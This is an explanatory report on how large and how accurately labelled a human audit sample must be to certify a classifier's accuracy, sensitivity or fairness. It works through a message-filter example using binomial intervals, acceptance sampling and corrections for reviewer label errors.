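# How large and how well labelled a human audit set must be to certify an AI classifier

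## What a human-labelled audit set is and what it is meant to prove

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, relevant and irrelevant documents in a lawsuit, or harmful and harmless messages. An audit set is a sample of those items that people label by hand. Auditors use it to measure the classifier, so they keep its items out of training. Nobody can read everything that a large classifier sorts, so auditors hope that a few hundred or a few thousand careful human judgements can substitute for reading it all.

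To make a human-labelled audit set, an auditor first decides which items the audit covers, for instance every message that people sent on a service in March. The auditor draws a random sample of these items and gives it to reviewers, who label each item using a written definition of the class. Often two reviewers label the same item separately and then settle any disagreement. The final label is the reference label, which the auditor treats as correct. The auditor then compares the classifier's decisions with the reference labels and counts the mismatches. Medical researchers, who test diagnostic kits in much the same way, used to call the benchmark a "gold standard". *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that they now increasingly say "reference standard", because the benchmark can itself be doubtful.

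In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an AI agent labelled 1,220 records of software changes, and two of the paper's authors audited a random sample of 293. They added 136 labels the agent had left out and removed 30 it had wrongly applied. So most of the agent's errors were omissions, which a single percentage score would not have shown.

Audits that have to satisfy a sceptical outsider need stricter rules. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013) wrote *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* with lawsuits in mind, where one side uses a classifier to find the documents it must hand over and a court may want proof that the search worked. In their scheme, the developers train the classifier however they like and declare it finished before they fix the size of the audit set. They then draw the set at random from items nobody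 has labelled yet and run the test once.

Scoring the classifier only once on the audit set matters. Developers often keep retraining, score each version on the same set, and stop when the score first reaches the target. But scores vary by chance around the true value, so this procedure tends to stop on a score that is too high. The reported score is therefore biased upward, even if every label is perfect.

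Certifying a classifier means showing, at a stated level of confidence, that a measure of its performance is above a stated threshold. The court wants a claim of this form, such as "we are 95% confident that this classifier finds more than 80% of the relevant documents". What the certification proves depends on which measure is used.

### The message filter

Take a filter that has sorted 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. It flags 18,900 messages. Of those, 9,000 really are harmful and 9,900 are false alarms. It misses the other 1,000 harmful messages, which sit among the 981,100 that it leaves alone. Statisticians lay such counts out in a confusion table:

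| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The usual measures all come from dividing one cell or total by another.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all messages that are harmful | 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of harmful messages that the filter flags | 9,000 / 10,000 = 90% |
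| Specificity | share of harmless messages that the filter leaves alone | 980,100 / 990,000 = 99% |
| False-alarm rate | share of harmless messages that the filter flags | 9,900 / 990,000 = 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged messages that are harmful | 9,000 / 18,900 = about 48% |
| Accuracy | share of all messages that the filter sorts correctly | 989,100 / 1,000,000 = 98.9% |

When positives are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare they are, so the measure most people choose is close to useless here. A filter that flagged nothing would classify the 990,000 harmless messages correctly and score 99.0%, slightly better than the real filter, while letting every harmful message through. Google makes the same point to developers with 100 tumours, 9 of them malignant. A model that finds only one of the nine and mislabels one benign tumour scores 91%, the same as a model that always answers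 "benign".

Sensitivity and specificity avoid this if they are reported together, since a filter that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. They are also fairly stable properties of a given test, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes, whereas precision changes with prevalence. If one message in ten were harmful and the filter kept its 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would catch 90,000 harmful messages per million and raise 9,000 false alarms, so its precision would rise to 91%. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, it would catch 90 per million and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision would be below 1%.

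Relevant messages can be that rare in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that around 0.01% of messages to its chatbot indicate possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and says that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

The table also shows that what an audit can measure depends on which messages the auditor reads. An auditor who reads only flagged messages can estimate precision with fairly little reading, since about half of them will be harmful, but learns nothing about the 1,000 harmful messages the classifier missed. To find those, the auditor must read unflagged messages, of which only about one in 981 is harmful. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports this limit in its own audit. Its reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen records of decisions from an annotated corpus and accepted 395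 as real decisions. But the sample contained only records that the annotation process had already produced, so the audit could not estimate how many decisions the process had missed.

### From an estimate to a certificate

In practice the auditor has only a sample of the cases in the full confusion table, and the sample gives an estimate with some uncertainty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical tests, and its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients. Of these, 51 have the disease and the new test detects 44 of them, so the estimated sensitivity is 86.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time by the same method, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

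Certification depends on the lower end of the sensitivity interval. On these figures the test meets a minimum of 70% but not one of 80%, although the estimate is above 80%. This doesn't show that the test is bad, because its sensitivity may well be 88%, and 51 sick patients are too few to prove it. The interval for specificity is much narrower, from 96.7% to 99.9%, partly because it is based on 169 healthy patients. The total of 220 patients is therefore a poor guide to how precisely the study measures sensitivity, and the same problem arises when people report only the total size of an audit set.

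### Too few items, wrong labels, the wrong sample

Suppose the auditor of the message filter draws 1,000 messages at random. About ten will be harmful, and the filter will have flagged about nine of those. The resulting estimate of 90% is correct, but its 95% interval runs from roughly 60% to 98%, which is too wide to be of much use to a court or a regulator. Labelling more messages would narrow the interval, and sampling theory gives formulas for how many to label. But the expense creates a strong incentive to stop early. In the lawsuits that Bagdouri and colleagues discuss, the reviewer may be an attorney billing $400 to $800 an hour or more.

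More labelling does not help if the labels are wrong. In that same sample, if labellers mistakenly marked ten of the 990 harmless messages as harmful, the audit would contain as many falsely labelled harmful messages as real ones. More labelling also does not help if the sample differs from what the classifier handles in use. The FDA guidance describes studies that include very healthy and severely ill people but skip the cases in between, which are typically the hardest to diagnose. Such studies make the test look more accurate than it is. An auditor could similarly overstate a message filter's accuracy by sampling only English messages, or only messages from before a new kind of scam appeared. Holding items back from training does not prevent this because, as software engineer Spurthi Tallam points out in the Hindustan Times, testing on unseen items is different from testing on representative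 ones.

Both faults are biases, which push the result systematically in one direction, and the FDA states plainly that adding subjects does not reduce bias. Adding subjects can even make matters worse in practice, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number and the result looks more trustworthy.

One well-known test set has both faults. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, invoices and memos. Its test portion is large, at 40,000 pages. Larson and Leach reviewed the whole collection in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. They also took models trained on RVL-CDIP and tested them on documents from other sources. Models that use only the page image lost 14 to 28 points of accuracy, while models that read the text lost 3 or 4.

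The best published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%. If about a tenth of the test labels are wrong, a model with that score must give the same wrong answer as the label on at least about 9% of the test pages, and the score counts those errors as correct. This may be partly because about 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, from which a model could learn the same mistakes.

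### When reviewers agree and are wrong

People who publish an audit usually defend their labels by reporting that the reviewers agreed with each other. Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy: two reviewers who call nearly everything harmless will agree nearly all the time. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often the two would coincide if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

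*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows how low kappa can be when one outcome is rare, even if raters usually agree. Two veterinary eye specialists graded the left eyes of 60 dogs for fitness to breed and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. But one specialist passed 58 dogs and the other passed 53, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 86%, and kappa was only 0.18. They failed eight dogs between them but agreed on only one of those. Kowalska and colleagues then rearranged the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, keeping the seven disagreements, and kappa rose to 0.77. A kappa from a task with rare positives is therefore not comparable with one from a balanced task, and the verbal grades that people attach to kappa values ("fair", "excellent") are, as Kowalska and colleagues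 say, somewhat arbitrary.

It also matters whose agreement a kappa measures. *RSI-Prime* reports a kappa of 0.866 between its two human reviewers on its quality judgements, which measures how consistent the reviewers are with each other. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, reports a kappa of 0.87 between automated labels and the consensus of human reviewers, which matched on 271 of 300 claims. Both kappas measure only agreement, so neither shows whether the human reviewers were right.

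Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for mistakes that two people make for the same reason. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement with error, which can come from the difficulty of the item, the reviewer's lasting habits, or passing circumstances such as fatigue. Item difficulty is the main problem here because it affects every reviewer at once. In the paper's example, two people judge the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. The correct answer is "false", but both answer "unverifiable" and do so again when asked a second time, which any agreement statistic would score as perfect.

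In an example from the FDA, 220 patients take both a new test and an older, imperfect one. The two tests agree on 211 patients (95.9%), but both are wrong about seven of those 211.

An expert check of an audit set has to include at least some of the cases on which everybody already agrees. This costs more, but it seems to be the only direct way to find out how often the reviewers are wrong together. If the expert reviews only the disagreements, the corrections can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so the agreement figure can only improve. According to the FDA's guidance, replacing the expert with a coin flip would improve it too. In the FDA's example, correcting only the disagreements raises the apparent agreement to 99.5% but leaves all seven shared errors in place.

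All of this assumes that a right answer exists, but sometimes the definition is too loose to give one. Tallam imagines a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. The reviewers are answering different questions, so neither has made a mistake. A majority vote would only hide the fact that nobody had decided what the chatbot was for. Chew and colleagues go further, allowing that the true label may differ between reviewers for judgements such as hate speech.

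For tests with no acceptable reference standard, the FDA advises reporting "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity", a weaker claim calculated in the same way. In the FDA's example, the new test has a positive percent agreement of 90.9% with the older test, but its true sensitivity is 86.3%.

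## Sampling theory: how many items are needed when every label is right

Even if reviewers label every item correctly, an audit can give a wrong answer, because the auditor reads only a sample and the classifier does better on some samples than it does overall. The sample size needed to make a wrong answer unlikely depends mostly on how rare the errors are and how far the classifier's true performance is above the required level. It hardly depends on the total number of items the sample is drawn from.

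### The binomial model and its intervals

An auditor draws n items at random and counts the classifier's errors. If the classifier is wrong on a share p of all items, the chance of seeing exactly k errors is

P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the binomial distribution, which also describes tosses of a biased coin. It assumes that the draws are independent of each other.

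The auditor knows the number of errors, k, and has to infer the error rate, p. Clopper and Pearson published the exact method in 1934. It rules out every value of p that would make the observed count too surprising. A certificate needs only an upper limit on the error rate, which is the p at which k or fewer errors would occur 5% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end instead.

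Many textbooks calculate an approximate 95% confidence interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) from the observed error rate p̂, where n is the number of items checked. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) strongly discourage this method in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* because it performs badly near 0 and 1, and auditors hope to find error rates near 0. If an auditor finds no errors in 50 items, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the classifier is certain to be perfect.

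The Wilson interval fixes most of this. It computes the standard error from each candidate value of p, where the shortcut uses p̂ throughout. Its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The FDA's interval for the test that detected 44 of 51 patients, 74.3% to 93.2%, is a Wilson interval. The exact method gives 73.7% to 94.3%. Wilson intervals cover the true value about 95% of the time on average but sometimes less, while exact intervals never fall below 95% and usually exceed it. For a certificate that somebody may challenge, the guarantee seems worth the slightly larger sample.

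### When the audit finds no errors

If the classifier's error rate is p, the chance that n random items contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. To certify that the rate is below p, the auditor needs this chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) describes it as taking enough items to expect three bad ones if the error rate were as high as the one you want to rule out. Certifying an error rate below 1% takes 299 error-free items, a rate below 0.5% takes 598, and a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. For 99% confidence, 3/p becomes about 4.6/p.

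The Wilson method would certify a classifier at the 1% bar after only 268 items with no errors. But a classifier with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 6.8% chance of making no errors on 268 items, so the actual confidence would be about 93% rather than the claimed 95%.

The formula does not depend on the size of the pool. It assumes that the auditor might draw the same item twice, and an auditor who never does needs somewhat fewer items. With Rivest's correction for this, the sample needed to detect at least one of b bad items among N is about N · (1 − e^(−3/b)). For a 1% error rate, this comes to about 260 items from a pool of 1,000 and 300 from a pool of a million. Rules like "check 1% of everything" therefore make little sense, because by the rule of three a 1% sample is large enough only if the pool contains at least 300 bad items.

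### A narrow margin is expensive

An auditor who finds one error can still certify an error rate below 1%, but only with a larger sample. The sample size when k errors are allowed is calculated the same way, using the probability of finding k or fewer errors instead of the probability of finding none. The auditor has to choose a row of this table before reading any of the sampled items.

| Errors allowed | Items needed to certify an error rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
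|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% | nearly 100% |

The 299-item audit is the smallest, but it fails a classifier with 99.5% accuracy more than three times out of four, even though that classifier meets the 99% bar. Giving this classifier an 80% chance of passing takes about 2,000 items. If its true accuracy were 99.25%, half as far above the bar, the same chance would take roughly 8,900. As a rule, the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true accuracy and the bar.

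The power of the test is the chance that a good classifier passes. In the certification scheme of Bagdouri and colleagues, developers estimate how far the classifier exceeds the target, then simulate many audits to find the smallest audit set that gives the power they want. More training improves the classifier and so shrinks the audit set it needs, but eventually each new training label costs more than it saves. Developers with one budget for both kinds of label should therefore aim well above the target, because a classifier that only just exceeds it needs the largest audit set.

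### Sensitivity depends on the number of positives

Accuracy uses every item in the audit set, but sensitivity uses only the positives. For a sensitivity near 90% with an interval of plus or minus 5 points, the usual planning formula gives

positives needed = 1.96² · 0.9 · 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139.

In the message filter, where 1% of messages are harmful, an auditor would have to label about 13,900 random messages to find 139 harmful ones. This would take about 230 hours at a minute per message. The same precision would require 1.39 million messages at the 0.01% prevalence that OpenAI estimated for signs of psychosis or mania.

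Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. If the filter catches 125 of 139 harmful messages, the exact interval runs from 83.7% to 94.4%, so the lower end is more than 6 points below the estimate. Raising the lower end to 85% takes about 200 harmful messages. The number of harmful messages also varies by chance, and a sample of 13,900 messages could easily contain 120 or 160.

A certificate needs fewer positives when the required sensitivity is well below the true sensitivity. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) tabulates the numbers for certifying 80% recall with 95% confidence. The table below shows a selection, and its last two columns apply these numbers to the message filter, whose true sensitivity is 90%.

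| Positives in the sample | Positives the classifier must catch | Random messages needed at 1% prevalence | Chance that the filter passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | about 1,400 | 23% |
| 50 | 45 | about 5,000 | 62% |
| 88 | 77 | about 8,800 | 83% |

Fourteen is the minimum because a classifier with 80% recall has a 4.4% chance of catching 14 out of 14, and a 5.5% chance of catching 13 out of 13. A test with a sample of 21 is no easier to pass than one with 14, because the classifier must still catch every one, while a sample of 22 allows one miss. Lewis and colleagues point out that a single labelling mistake could have large consequences when the test requires a perfect score.

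### Sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately

Positives are rare in a random sample, but the auditor can use the classifier to find them. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the items into groups, samples each group separately, and weights the results by the size of each group. For the message filter, the natural groups are the 18,900 flagged and the 981,100 unflagged messages.

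About 380 flagged messages are enough to estimate precision to within 5 percentage points, and reading them takes between six and seven hours. For sensitivity, stratifying reduces the reading much less than people tend to expect. If the auditor reads 5,000 unflagged messages and finds the expected five harmful ones, the exact interval for the rate implies between about 320 and 2,290 missed messages in the whole unflagged pool. Even if the auditor knew that the filter had caught 9,000 harmful messages, its sensitivity could be anything from about 80% to 97%.

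Sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately barely reduces the number needed, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the misses, and a random sample of all messages already consists mostly of unflagged ones. Getting to plus or minus 5 points takes about 12,400 unflagged messages and 1,000 flagged ones, only slightly fewer than the 13,900 a simple random sample would need.

The auditor also has to label some unflagged messages. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on flagged messages alone cannot give a bound that is both valid and useful, however they are analysed. If an auditor labels only flagged messages, the labels would be the same even if every unflagged message were harmful, and so would the reported bound. To be valid in that case, the bound has to allow for the whole unflagged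 pool being harmful, which makes it useless for the actual pool.

They also show that a minimum number of labels is unavoidable. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out m or more misses among N unflagged items, with a 5% risk of wrongly ruling them out and an 80% chance of success when there are none. The auditor must then label at least 0.75 · N/m unflagged items on average, even if the results so far guide the choice of each new item. Ruling out 1,000 or more misses in the filter's unflagged pool would take at least 740 labels on average. Simple random sampling needs about 2,940, all of them harmless, so a cleverer design could reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of about four. These figures are for the favourable case in which the filter has no misses, but the real filter has 1,000.

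To certify sensitivity, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine an exact lower bound on the positives caught with an exact upper bound on the positives missed:

sensitivity ≥ (flagged share · lower bound) / (flagged share · lower bound + unflagged share · upper bound).

The auditor divides the 5% error allowance between the bounds. With an equal split, an auditor who finds 476 harmful messages among 1,000 flagged ones and five among 5,000 unflagged ones can use the formula to certify a sensitivity of about 79%, while the estimate from the same data is 90%.

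Certificates about missed items can sound much stronger than they are, because a small share of a huge pool may be most of what the classifier was supposed to find. An auditor who reads 299 unflagged messages and finds nothing harmful can truthfully report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of unflagged messages are harmful. But 1% of the unflagged pool is 9,811 messages, so the filter might be missing more harmful messages than it catches. With the filter as it is, an audit of this size would find nothing harmful about 74% of the time.

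Dividing the unflagged messages by score can improve the estimate of misses, since classifiers usually score each item and most misses probably fall just below the threshold. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages contain 800 of the 1,000 misses. A sample of 2,500 from this group would contain about 40 of them, enough for a decent estimate of the group's total. But another 2,500 from the remaining 931,100 would probably contain none, and that result would still be consistent with about 1,100 misses there. The auditor may have good reason to believe that the low-scoring messages are clean, but that belief depends on scores from the classifier being audited.

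### Accepting or rejecting without an estimate

Sometimes nobody needs to know the error rate, only whether it is good enough. Factories have used acceptance sampling for this since the 1940s. The buyer and the seller agree on an acceptable error rate a and an unacceptable rate r, then look for the smallest sample size n and error limit c such that

P(c or fewer errors, if the rate is a) ≥ 1 − α,
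P(c or fewer errors, if the rate is r) ≤ β.

Here α is the chance of rejecting a good batch and β is the chance of accepting a bad one. The bottom row of the accuracy table above is a plan of this kind, with a = 0.5%, r = 1%, α just under 20% and β = 5%.

The larger savings come from deciding item by item. After each item, Abraham Wald's sequential test updates a ratio: the likelihood of the results so far at the bad rate, divided by their likelihood at the good rate. In the example, each error doubles the ratio and each correct item lowers it by about 0.5%. The auditor accepts the classifier when the ratio falls to 1/16 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 4.75, limits set by β = 5% and α = 20%. By Wald's approximation, a classifier with 99.5% accuracy gets a verdict after about 1,230 items on average, compared with 1,940 for the fixed plan. The auditor can validly check the results after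 every item because the limits already account for repeated checks.

Klie and colleagues applied acceptance sampling to human labels, with an expert checking batches of annotations. The same mathematics applies to a classifier. They report that acceptance sampling needs up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. In one test, on film reviews with about 2% of the labels wrong, a confidence interval needed at least 992 checks under their stricter settings. A single acceptance sample needed 682, and a sequential test capped at a maximum length needed 462 on average. On a set of news sentences with 6.4% errors, the sequential test usually rejected the labels after about 92 checks, because very high error rates take fewer checks to detect.

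Acceptance sampling does not always need fewer checks. Under the looser settings, a single acceptance sample for the film reviews took 305 checks, more than the 260 needed for the smaller confidence interval. An uncapped sequential test took 620 because the true error rate lay between the "acceptable" and "unacceptable" rates, which delayed a decision. Klie and colleagues say the statistical guarantees are the same, but their plans accept a batch at the unacceptable rate 10% of the time under the strict settings and 20% under the loose ones. An auditor who wants 95% confidence therefore needs a stricter plan, with more checks. Accepting a batch also does not give the auditor a usable estimate of the error rate.

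Lewis and colleagues use similar ideas to decide when lawyers can stop reading. In the reviews they study, a classifier ranks the documents, people read from the top, and their decisions retrain the classifier. A common rule is to label a random sample of relevant documents beforehand and stop once the review has found 80% of that sample. On average, this rule ends the review too early. In their simplest example, the target is 50% recall, and with a sample of ten documents the review stops at an expected recall of about 45%. They instead set a higher count in advance, such as 45 out of 50 sample documents, and stop when the review has found that many.

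A larger sample often makes the whole review cheaper, because with a small sample the lawyers have to overshoot their target, and the last few relevant documents are the hardest to find. In tests on news stories, the worst-case cost for one topic was 14 times higher with a sample of 14 positives than with 30.

### Comparing groups

An overall certificate is weak evidence about small groups. If 2% of the filter's messages are in a particular language, about three of the 139 harmful messages in a random sample will be in that language. An auditor who cares about that group has to sample it separately.

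Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for testing whether a classifier performs worse on one group than on another. With the best split between the groups, the total sample is

n = ((z₁ + z₂) · (σ₁ + σ₂) / (τ − t))²,

where τ is the gap the auditor expects, t is the gap the auditor is willing to tolerate, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how variable the metric is in each group, and z₁ and z₂ are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The auditor should divide the sample in proportion to σ₁ and σ₂, so equal halves are usually not optimal.

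Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful messages in English and 80% in Spanish, and no gap is tolerable. Detecting the difference takes about 385 harmful messages, 165 in English and 220 in Spanish. At 1% prevalence, the auditor would have to label roughly 38,500 messages, nearly three times as many as are needed for the overall sensitivity.

These formulas suit an outside auditor who wants to prove that a gap exists. A company that wants to prove its classifier is fair can't use a failure to find a gap as evidence, because a small enough audit will nearly always fail to find one. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors reverse the test and assume a gap exists unless the audit provides enough evidence against it.

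Certifying many groups at once requires more items per group. If an auditor certifies ten groups separately at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one false certificate can approach 40%. Allowing each group a 0.5% chance of a false certificate keeps the overall chance to at most 5%. To certify an error rate below 1% when the sample contains no errors, the auditor then needs 528 items per group instead of 299, or 5,280 in total.

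### Reuse, repeated looks, clusters and drift

These numbers assume that the auditor fixed the classifier and the test before seeing any audit labels. Suppose an auditor plans to read 299 items, finds one error, and extends the sample to 473 because the table allows one error there. After a second error, the auditor extends it again to 628. Each test alone would pass a classifier with an error rate of exactly 1% about 5% of the time, but extending the sample gives that classifier three chances to pass and raises the total probability to about 9%.

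According to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, once developers have seen the audit labels, or even learned whether the classifier passed, they cannot use those labels to certify a classifier they designed in response. The old set can become training data, but the next certificate needs a fresh set or a procedure that allowed for several rounds from the start.

Developers who only want to choose a threshold can do so with fewer labelled items. They list the candidate thresholds in advance and first test the one that flags the most messages. They then test thresholds that flag progressively fewer messages until one fails, and keep the last one that passed. They don't need to correct for multiple tests, provided they also fix the target for missed messages in advance. They can end up with a threshold that misses too many messages only if they wrongly pass the first such threshold in the list, which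 happens at most 5% of the time.

Repeatedly estimating a classifier's performance before certification can lead to more failed audits, even when the audit set stays sealed. In Bagdouri and colleagues' experiments, the developers kept re-estimating performance on their training data and went to certification as soon as training plus audit seemed to fit a budget of 10,000 labels. They had planned for a 93% chance of passing, but only 79% of the classifiers passed, because the first estimate that looked good enough was often too high by chance. The certificates stayed valid because the audit set was new.

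The binomial model also assumes independent items, and messages from one conversation or one spammer tend to be right or wrong together. Survey statisticians handle this with a design effect,

1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. If an auditor reads whole conversations of 20 messages and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 299 messages carry about as much information as 103 independent ones. The safest remedy is to draw at most one message per conversation. Alternatively the auditor can treat the conversation as the item, much as Klie and colleagues recommend sampling whole sentences or images when the labels inside them depend on each other.

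Drift is harder to handle, because no calculation on the original sample can detect it. Suppose a filter was 99.5% accurate in March, but by June a new scam makes up 2% of all messages and the filter gets 60% of those wrong. Its accuracy has fallen to 98.3%, so the March certificate for 99% no longer holds. A fresh random sample of 149 messages has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of the scam, so even small regular audits can give a warning, but they are too small to renew the certificate.

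Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a partial safeguard against foreseeable changes. The auditor generates variants of known harmful items, for example by rewording them, and certifies how often the classifier misses the variants. The guarantee covers only the kinds of variation declared beforehand, so it would not cover a scam that nobody had thought of.

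## Measurement theory: what wrong labels do to the result

Sampling formulas assume that every reference label is right. When some labels are wrong, the auditor measures how often the classifier agrees with the labels, and this can be higher or lower than its true accuracy.

### Independent errors

Take a two-class task in which the classifier's true accuracy is a and a share e of the reference labels are wrong. Suppose that reviewers make mistakes equally often in both classes, and that their mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's. The classifier then matches the label when both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − e), and when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. Its measured accuracy is

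a′ = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 97% and a classifier with 99% accuracy scores about 96%. With 1,000 items, the 95% interval for the second classifier typically runs from 94.9% to 97.3%. With 100,000 items, it narrows to between 95.9% and 96.2%, but neither interval contains the true accuracy of 99%.

Wrong labels affect strict certificates most. An audit of 299 items can certify an error rate below 1% only if the classifier matches every label. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier passes about once in 9,000 audits. Even if only one label in a thousand is wrong, it fails about a quarter of the time.

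Wrong labels distort comparisons between classifiers less. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that independent label errors multiply the expected accuracy gap between two classifiers by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of wrong labels. With 3% wrong labels, a one-point lead shrinks to 0.94 points on average, so the better classifier is still ahead on average.

### Errors that the classifier shares

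Independence is a convenient assumption, but often a poor one. Let s be the share of wrongly labelled items on which the classifier gives the same wrong answer as the label. In a two-class task,

a′ = a + e(2s − 1).

If the classifier is right on every item that the reviewers got wrong, s is 0 and the score is too low by e. If it repeats all their mistakes, s is 1 and the score is too high by e. With 3% wrong labels, a score of 97% could therefore mean a true accuracy anywhere from 94% to 100%. The score is too high whenever the classifier repeats more than half of the reviewers' mistakes.

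A classifier is likely to repeat the reviewers' errors when it learned from labels made by the same reviewers, or when the same misleading wording fools both. The best model on the tobacco documents in RVL-CDIP must repeat nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels, assuming that wrong labels are as common in the test pages as in the rest of the collection.

An auditor who can't rule out shared errors has to allow for the worst case. If up to 0.5% of the labels may be wrong, the auditor can certify a true error rate below 1% only by showing that the measured error rate is below 0.5%. This takes 598 error-free items instead of 299. If up to 1% of the labels may be wrong, no sample is large enough to certify a true error rate below 1%.

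### Rare positives

When one class is rare, reviewers who make very different mistakes can have the same overall label error rate. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes label errors with a table of probabilities, T(i, j), the chance that an item of true class i gets the label j. The overall error rate averages over this table. In the message filter, where 1% of messages are harmful, a reviewer who wrongly calls 1% of harmless messages harmful has the same 0.99% error rate as one who makes no false alarms but misses 99% of the harmful messages.

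Suppose the reviewers are of the first kind and recognise every harmful message. The 981,100 unflagged messages include 980,100 harmless ones, and the reviewers call 9,801 of these harmful. Together with the 1,000 real misses, the filter now seems to have missed about 10,800 harmful messages. Among the flagged messages the reviewers add only 99 false alarms to the 9,000 real catches. The measured sensitivity is

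9,099 / (9,099 + 10,801) ≈ 46%,

although the filter really catches 90%. Its measured precision barely moves, from 47.6% to 48.1%.

| Harmless messages that reviewers call harmful | Apparent misses | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.01% | about 1,100 | 89% |
| 0.1% | about 2,000 | 82% |
| 1% | about 10,800 | 46% |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 16% |

If the reviewers wrongly flag more than about one harmless message in 780, measured sensitivity drops below 80%, and labelling more messages only makes the filter more certain to fail an 80% threshold. The drop is larger for rarer classes. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a filter with the same true sensitivity and specificity would have a measured sensitivity of about 2%.

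These figures assume that the reviewers' false alarms fall evenly on flagged and unflagged messages, but they probably cluster on borderline messages, which the filter also tends to flag. Measured sensitivity would be 95% if the reviewers' 9,900 false alarms were on the same messages as the filter's 9,900, and 45% if they were all on unflagged messages. The same reviewer error rate could therefore make the filter look slightly better than it is or much worse.

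Reviewers' failures to recognise harmful messages do less damage if they are independent of the filter's errors. If reviewers overlook 10% of the harmful messages the filter caught and 10% of those it missed, they leave 8,100 apparent catches and 900 apparent misses, and the measured sensitivity is still 90%. But the messages a filter misses are often hard for people too. If reviewers recognise everything the filter caught and overlook half of what it missed, its measured sensitivity rises to about 95%.

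### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists met this problem when they estimated how common a disease was from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here sensitivity and specificity refer to the reviewers. In the example, reviewers with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99% call 1.101% of the unflagged messages harmful. The formula gives a true share of 0.102%, or 1,000 messages, which is correct.

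The correction removes the bias but adds variance. In a sample of 5,000 unflagged messages, reviewers would call about 55 harmful, and about 50 of those would be false alarms. The auditor subtracts the 50, but the chance variation in the 55 remains. With perfect labels, the estimate of 1,000 misses would have a margin of error of about 870. After the correction, the margin is about 2,900, and reducing it to 870 would take 11 times as many messages. In nearly a quarter of such audits, reviewers would call fewer than 50 messages harmful, making the estimated number of misses negative.

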